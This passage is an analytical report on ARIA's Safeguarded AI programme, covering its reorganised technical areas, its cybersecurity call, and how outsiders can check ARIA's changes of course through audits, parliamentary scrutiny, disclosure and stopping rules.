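In the v2.0 thesis, Ammann reduced the programme to two technical areas. Tooling remained the first, and applications moved from third to second, taking the number of the cancelled machine-learning area. TA2 therefore refers to the £18m non-profit in documents from 2025 and to applications such as cybersecurity in documents from after the change.

In May 2026 ARIA had no money left to allocate to tooling, but it still had money for applications, and it opened the cybersecurity call that month. Ammann wants to extend the kinds of system that people can verify, from simple programs to physical equipment in an uncertain environment, and to bring the results closer to everyday use, from toy examples to software that survives updates and attacks. A team could do very well at one and badly at the other. For example, a flawless proof about an imaginary power grid would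 be of little use to a grid operator, and a verified login server could protect thousands of companies without extending the range of systems that anyone can model.

The thesis ends with four groups of open questions. Ammann asks whether the most advanced AI models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030", and how quickly the programme can move beyond cybersecurity, which might justify another applications call in 2027. She also asks how the tools and verified products can remain useful after the programme, and what new problems would follow from success. On the advertised figures, the money for a 2027 call would have to come from the same £6.6m as any increase for tooling.

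Ammann intends to regularly reset what counts as an ambitious target, because nobody can forecast AI progress well. Cybersecurity teams will do this after every eight-week sprint. This is a sensible response to Dalrymple abandoning his plan for machine learning after about a year and a half, but it suits short projects much better than the backend. A team can take on a harder login server every two months, but it couldn't expect to finish a database if it changed the design that often. The thesis gives no dates for the tooling area apart from the end of the programme, so the backend teams still need a fixed list of what their first usable version must do.

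ARIA moved the whole programme into a different opportunity space on 3 August 2026. Obadia and Ammann's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2026) defines the new space around trust between people and machines, which they consider a growing bottleneck. The new space also contains a programme called Scaling Trust. ARIA says on the page for Dalrymple's *Mathematics for Safe AI* (2023), which defined the old space, that the old remit continues in full and that the move affected no active funding. For Creators, the move seems to have been mostly administrative.

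### Enlarging the project or leaving it alone

If ARIA had not changed the tooling area's scope, the teams might have finished on time but had nobody to give their work to, because the programme had stopped funding the customers for a toolkit built only for grid controllers. The modelling language had to be very general anyway, so restricting it to batteries and power lines would also have been wasteful.

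ARIA took a risk by enlarging the project with little time left. Dalrymple announced the wider scope 25 months before the programme's end, and Ammann published the detailed requirements with about 19 months to go. New engineers would have to learn a half-finished design from the people who are trying to finish it. The contracts also don't match the plan, because ARIA promised the existing teams that their objectives wouldn't change, while the objectives of the area as a whole grew considerably. ARIA hasn't said who will do the additional work.

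The wider toolkit could also end up without users inside the programme. Dalrymple's applications teams were supposed to try out the tools, but the cybersecurity teams may use any tools they like. A team with six weeks to verify a server will reasonably choose an established proof assistant over an unfinished backend. Ammann's tools would then have to compete with software that other people have been improving for years, without the help of demanding users inside the programme.

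Widening the scope was still probably the better choice, because the original toolkit had lost its purpose. But ARIA should have widened it in stages. The backend teams could first build a small version that stores one kind of software model, checks proofs about it and lets a few agents work at once. At least one cybersecurity team could agree to use it for a sprint. Scientific models and informal knowledge could wait until that worked. If no cybersecurity team has tried the backend by the spring of 2027, ARIA would do better to spend the remaining months making a smaller toolkit reliable than adding new kinds of model.

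## How ARIA's changes of plan can be checked

Between September 2025 and May 2026, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning award, dropped the second phase of the applications work and enlarged the tooling area. Parliament deliberately gave ARIA the freedom to change course, so the changes alone aren't evidence of bad management. It is harder to check whether ARIA used that freedom well, because it explained each change publicly only after deciding on it, when almost any decision can be made to sound reasonable.

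### How DARPA-style agencies stop work

Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, told MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee how the agency decides to stop a project (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025). Every quarter, Programme Directors ask whether each project can still contribute to the programme and whether the team is working as intensely as ARIA expects. If not, they have what Gur called "a hard conversation" with the team. ARIA also rates projects red, amber or green, and Gur said the agency celebrated early red ratings because they showed that it was learning. Suraj Bramhavar, who runs ARIA's programme on cheaper AI hardware, decided within six months that two of his projects weren't what he had thought, and moved to close them.

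ARIA considers milestones when making these decisions, but they don't determine the outcome. Creators accept in ARIA's standard research agreement (ARIA, 2024) that they work "at the direction of and for the benefit of ARIA's programmes".

The agency expects many projects to fail. Matt Clifford, its founding chair, told the MPs that ARIA shouldn't start a programme unless its success would justify the agency's existence even if everything else failed. By March 2026 ARIA had approved 15 programmes. If each independently had a one in ten chance of such a success, the chance of at least one would be 79%. On this view, a director does more harm by keeping a hopeless project going than by starting it, because the money could have gone to something better.

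There is some research on whether programme directors' discretion improves results, mostly about ARPA-E, the DARPA-style US energy agency that Gur helped to set up. *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney, found that ARPA-E's directors preferred proposals that divided the reviewers, especially if at least one reviewer was very enthusiastic. So the directors used their discretion to take risks, but this doesn't show that taking them improved results.

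In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by the Advanced Research Projects Agency-Energy* (2020), Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with other clean-technology companies. The funded start-ups did better at patenting than all the comparison groups. As businesses, they did better than the rejected applicants, but not detectably better than other clean-technology start-ups.

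This is encouraging, but it reflects the combined effect of everything about ARPA-E, including its money, reputation and choice of companies. To measure the value of being able to stop projects, researchers would need to compare two similar groups of projects, one that directors could cancel and one with guaranteed funding. No agency seems to have tried this.

DARPA's famous successes are weaker evidence, because people remember them and forget the failures. They also don't all support quick cancellation. Gur's own example was DARPA's early funding of mRNA technology, which showed promise in immunology after a few years and proved its value in the pandemic after about a decade, so an impatient director might well have stopped the funding.

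### Who can hold ARIA to account

The department that sponsors ARIA sees little of ARIA's individual decisions. ARIA's finance staff request cash from the department's finance staff, and Gur said these requests don't lead to discussions of particular programmes. In its agreement on ARIA's independence, the UK government asked for "a minimal level of accountability" for the agency's public money. ARIA's board doesn't examine individual projects either. Clifford said ARIA would probably be much less successful if the board did.

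The chief executive answers to Parliament. Under the framework agreement, DSIT expects her to give evidence to the Public Accounts Committee when summoned, and to report to the department on ARIA's progress towards its objectives. The Act lets ARIA favour research with a high risk of failure, so a project's failure alone isn't fair grounds for complaint, but ignoring evidence, treating applicants badly or learning nothing would be.

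ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) mentions that the agency redirected parts of Safeguarded AI to strengthen the tooling, but not that it had cancelled an £18m competition. It also does not show whether the tooling area received the £18m. ARIA's research spending rose from £16.5m to £128.5m in a year, but the agency treats itself as a single segment for accounting purposes, so it gives no separate analysis of its activities.

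The accounts also show that ARIA didn't record the cost of the cancelled competition as a loss. It reported £20,492 of "fruitless payments" for the year, so it can't have counted the grants of up to £1m in total that it offered machine-learning teams for writing proposals. That is defensible, because the teams did the work ARIA paid for.

The National Audit Office audits ARIA's accounts. In July 2026 its head, Gareth Davies, confirmed that they gave a true and fair view and that ARIA had used the money for the purposes Parliament intended. He had no further observations. This kind of audit can catch unlawful or badly recorded spending, but it doesn't cover whether stopping a competition was wise. ARIA's internal auditors, Forvis Mazars, gave its main controls for monitoring programmes their highest rating, but such controls don't ensure that ARIA makes good decisions about those programmes.

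ARIA added "portfolio management too passive" to its list of main strategic risks, and introduced annual reviews of whether each programme is still relevant and focused on the most pressing scientific questions. Outsiders could probably answer many of their questions by reading the review of Safeguarded AI, but ARIA doesn't seem to have published it.

The Commons committee can ask questions that an auditor wouldn't. At its hearing on 3 September 2025, Gur praised Safeguarded AI and described a project by the University of Birmingham and AstraZeneca to let AI control the manufacture of medicines. Nobody mentioned the £18m competition, which ARIA probably cancelled within the next few weeks. Clifford told the committee that ARIA had not yet had to make big decisions about moving money towards what works, and that he hoped to discuss them next time. He suggested another hearing in 2026 with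 Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher, where the committee could ask her about the cancellation.

None of these bodies can easily reverse a decision about research. Gur didn't want committees to have a veto because he thought they would make ARIA too cautious. But for its programme on cooling the climate, ARIA appointed outside experts who can see all the project information and make their concerns public without permission. A similar group for Safeguarded AI could have commented on the cancellations but not blocked them.

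### Freedom of information and official reviews

ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, although DARPA is subject to the American equivalent. Clifford defended the exemption, saying that it spares a small agency a lot of administration and that ARIA publishes far more than it has to. The claim about publishing is partly true. ARIA published the proposals and contracts for its climate cooling programme after public criticism, but it hasn't published the governance plans that it paid machine-learning teams to write.

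DSIT requires ARIA to publish how its programme funding is spread across the regions and, except where national security prevents this, who receives it. DSIT is subject to freedom-of-information law, so people can ask it for anything it holds about ARIA. But ARIA doesn't have to supply documents to help DSIT answer, and DSIT probably holds few useful ones because it takes little part in ARIA's decisions.

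ARIA must also follow the Environmental Information Regulations, which give the public a separate right to environmental information. The news organisation Democracy for Sale won a legal challenge in 2025 that confirmed that the regulations apply to ARIA. Someone might be able to use them to ask about a project on balancing the grid, but probably not about the reasons for cancelling a machine-learning competition.

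An official review might have filled some of these gaps. DSIT had promised to review and update its framework agreement with ARIA by January 2026. In June 2026, the government's web page for the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency framework agreement* (2023) still gave April 2023 as the date of its last update. ARIA has arranged an external review of how well its board works and will publish the findings in its next annual report. The government doesn't seem to have published any broader review of ARIA's work in 2025 or 2026.

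### The awards to American companies

Journalists have learned a lot about ARIA's awards from the lists of recipients it publishes. In 2026, Amin and Wichers reported on 12 companies in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, a joint investigation by Democracy for Sale and the *Guardian*. Nine of the companies were based in the US, and the other three had American headquarters and had set up British branches shortly before receiving their awards. Together they received £52m, or 13%, of the £400m that ARIA had allocated in two years.

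Some of the details are embarrassing. Pillar VC, a venture capital firm, incorporated a British subsidiary and got £10.9m the next day. ARIA awarded nearly £9m to Rain Neuromorphics, a chip company backed by OpenAI's Sam Altman, and the journalists couldn't tell whether it was still trading. ARIA has closed one of its two contracts with the company.

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, said it was "unclear" how funding such firms met the Act's aims of benefiting the UK, or the government's commitment to regional innovation. ARIA replied that over 80% of its funding goes to UK-based teams, and that it funds foreign organisations to bring scientific capabilities to Britain, with contracts that protect the benefits. According to its annual report, 14.6% of the research funding it awarded in 2025–26 went abroad, which supports the figure. But a new British subsidiary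 of an American company may count as UK-based, so the figure doesn't fully resolve Onwurah's concern.

Several companies brought work to the UK. Motif Neurotech said that more than half of its £5m was paying for work by a British start-up, and that it now employed engineers in London. These benefits are real, but ARIA could defend itself better if it published what each foreign company had promised and whether the company had delivered it.

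The journalists Amin and Wichers don't mention Safeguarded AI. They name six companies, which received about £43m in total, but not the other six, which shared about £9m. Some of that £9m could have come from Safeguarded AI, but there is no evidence that it did.

### A checklist for a change of course

An outsider can't repeat ARIA's decisions, but can look for the records that a careful decision should leave behind:

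1. A written assumption. The original plan should state what has to remain true for the work to be worthwhile, such as that ordinary AI models won't soon be able to write the necessary proofs.
2. A trigger set in advance. This is an observation, preferably with a number and a date, that would make ARIA reconsider.
3. A dated decision, so that nobody can later justify it with evidence that didn't exist at the time.
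4. The alternatives ARIA considered, including leaving the plan alone.
5. The cost to those affected, such as applicants' unpaid work and the delay to teams that relied on the cancelled work.
6. The new use of the money, with amounts and recipients.
7. A later test that could show that the change was a mistake.

The table applies this list to the three changes. "Not found" means that ARIA doesn't seem to have published the item.

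| Item | Machine-learning award | Second phase of applications | Enlarged tooling area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written assumption | Partly: implied by the plan, stated only afterwards | Partly: stated when ARIA dropped the phase | Published: AI writes software faster than people can verify it |
| Trigger set in advance | Not found | Not found | Not found |
| Dated decision | Partly: explanation dated 28 November 2025, decision undated | Partly: early 2026, exact day not found | Partly: announced in November 2025, detailed in May 2026 |
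| Alternatives considered | Not found, apart from finishing the competition and probably choosing nobody | Partly: extensions for a few teams | Partly: compared with paying for specialised AI |
| Cost to those affected | Not found | Partly: current projects could finish, other costs not found | Partly: existing contracts unchanged, extra work not estimated |
| New use of the money | Partly: £18m for tooling, recipients not found | Published: cybersecurity, with the sum and number of projects | Partly: same £18m, recipients not found |
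| Later test | Not found | Partly: attacks on the new software, but no test of leaving physical systems | Partly: general goals, but no dated pass mark |

ARIA set no public trigger for any of the three changes. It came closest when it asked applicants for the machine-learning grant to forecast AI progress, because it could have based a trigger on their answers.

The lack of a trigger mattered most for the applications work. Dalrymple and his colleagues gave openly available, dangerous AI as their reason for the change, but they hadn't defined what would count as such AI, so someone who disagrees can't use a particular model to show that they were wrong.

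ARIA could easily fill several other gaps. It must know when it cancelled the machine-learning competition and how many teams had applied, and publishing these facts would harm nobody. Naming the recipients of the £18m is more important, because ARIA has to publish whom it funds.

Even the published records need to be read with care. In a list of planned purchases from spring 2025, ARIA (2025) labelled a £1m machine-learning award as Phase 2, although its amount and its length of three and a half months match Phase 1. Someone who relied on the label could conclude that the £18m Phase 2 grant had been cut to £1m.

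### Sound decisions and lucky results

Whether ARIA's decision turns out well or badly doesn't prove whether it was a good decision. If general AI models can do all of the cancelled organisation's work by the end of 2027, people will probably say that ARIA was right, even though a bad decision can also turn out well.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the organisation would have been worth £40m to the programme if general models failed to acquire its abilities, and £5m, for its independent board, if they succeeded. With a 70% chance that the models would succeed, the organisation's expected value is 0.3 × £40m + 0.7 × £5m, or £15.5m. That is less than the £18m grant, so ARIA should stop. With a 50% chance, the expected value is £22.5m, and ARIA should continue. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 63%.

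A reviewer should therefore ask whether the evidence in September 2025 supported a chance above 63% that the models would catch up. If it supported 70%, stopping was correct, even though there was a 30% chance that they wouldn't. Stopping was a mistake if the evidence supported only 50%, even if the models of 2027 turn out to be impressive.

Dalrymple didn't publish a probability like this. In his November interview with ARIA, he forecast that "many" of the abilities would arrive "soon", which is too vague to score. The timing of the decision was also partly luck, because it depended on Ant Rowstron's question. An agency shouldn't have to rely on someone happening to ask the right question at a meeting.

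ARIA could learn more by recording a probability for every major change and comparing these forecasts with the results. If it made 20 forecasts at 70%, about 14 should come true. If the 70% figure were accurate, eight or fewer would come true only about once in 200 times, so a result that low would probably mean ARIA's directors were overconfident. This assumes the forecasts are independent. Twenty forecasts about the speed of AI progress could all be wrong for the same reason, so ARIA would need to include forecasts from its programmes on plants, brains and the weather.

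### Whether to publish stopping rules

A stopping rule for the machine-learning award might have read, "If a general-purpose model solves 60% of our verification problems by 1 September 2025, we will end the competition." Medical researchers often set similar rules before a trial so that they don't keep giving patients a harmful drug or end the trial early because of a few good results.

Applicants would benefit most from such a rule. They could have tested the latest models on the problems before deciding whether to spend the summer on a 50-page proposal. A public rule would also make it harder for a director to continue a project out of pride or invent a reason for ending it. It would also give MPs something specific to ask about, which they lack now.

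The main objection is that nobody knows in advance which measurement will matter. A model might solve 60% of the chosen problems because they resemble its training data, and still be useless for a real power grid. If a good project failed the chosen test, ARIA would have to stop it or break its own rule. ARIA hires Programme Directors partly to notice things that a fixed rule would miss.

Published rules also encourage manipulation. A team that helps to write the test problems could protect its funding by making them slightly too hard for general models. Good researchers might also refuse to leave secure jobs for a project with a public cancellation date. But Dalrymple had already warned applicants that he might choose nobody, and researchers can plan around a known date more easily than a vague risk.

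ARIA can avoid most of these problems if the trigger leads to a review instead of automatic cancellation. The Programme Director would have to publish a short explanation within, say, four weeks, and could still decide to continue. If a public threshold would distort the research, ARIA could give it to the National Audit Office in a sealed document and publish it after the decision. This would have cost very little for an £18m award. For a theory project of £160,000, the quarterly conversation with the director is probably enough.
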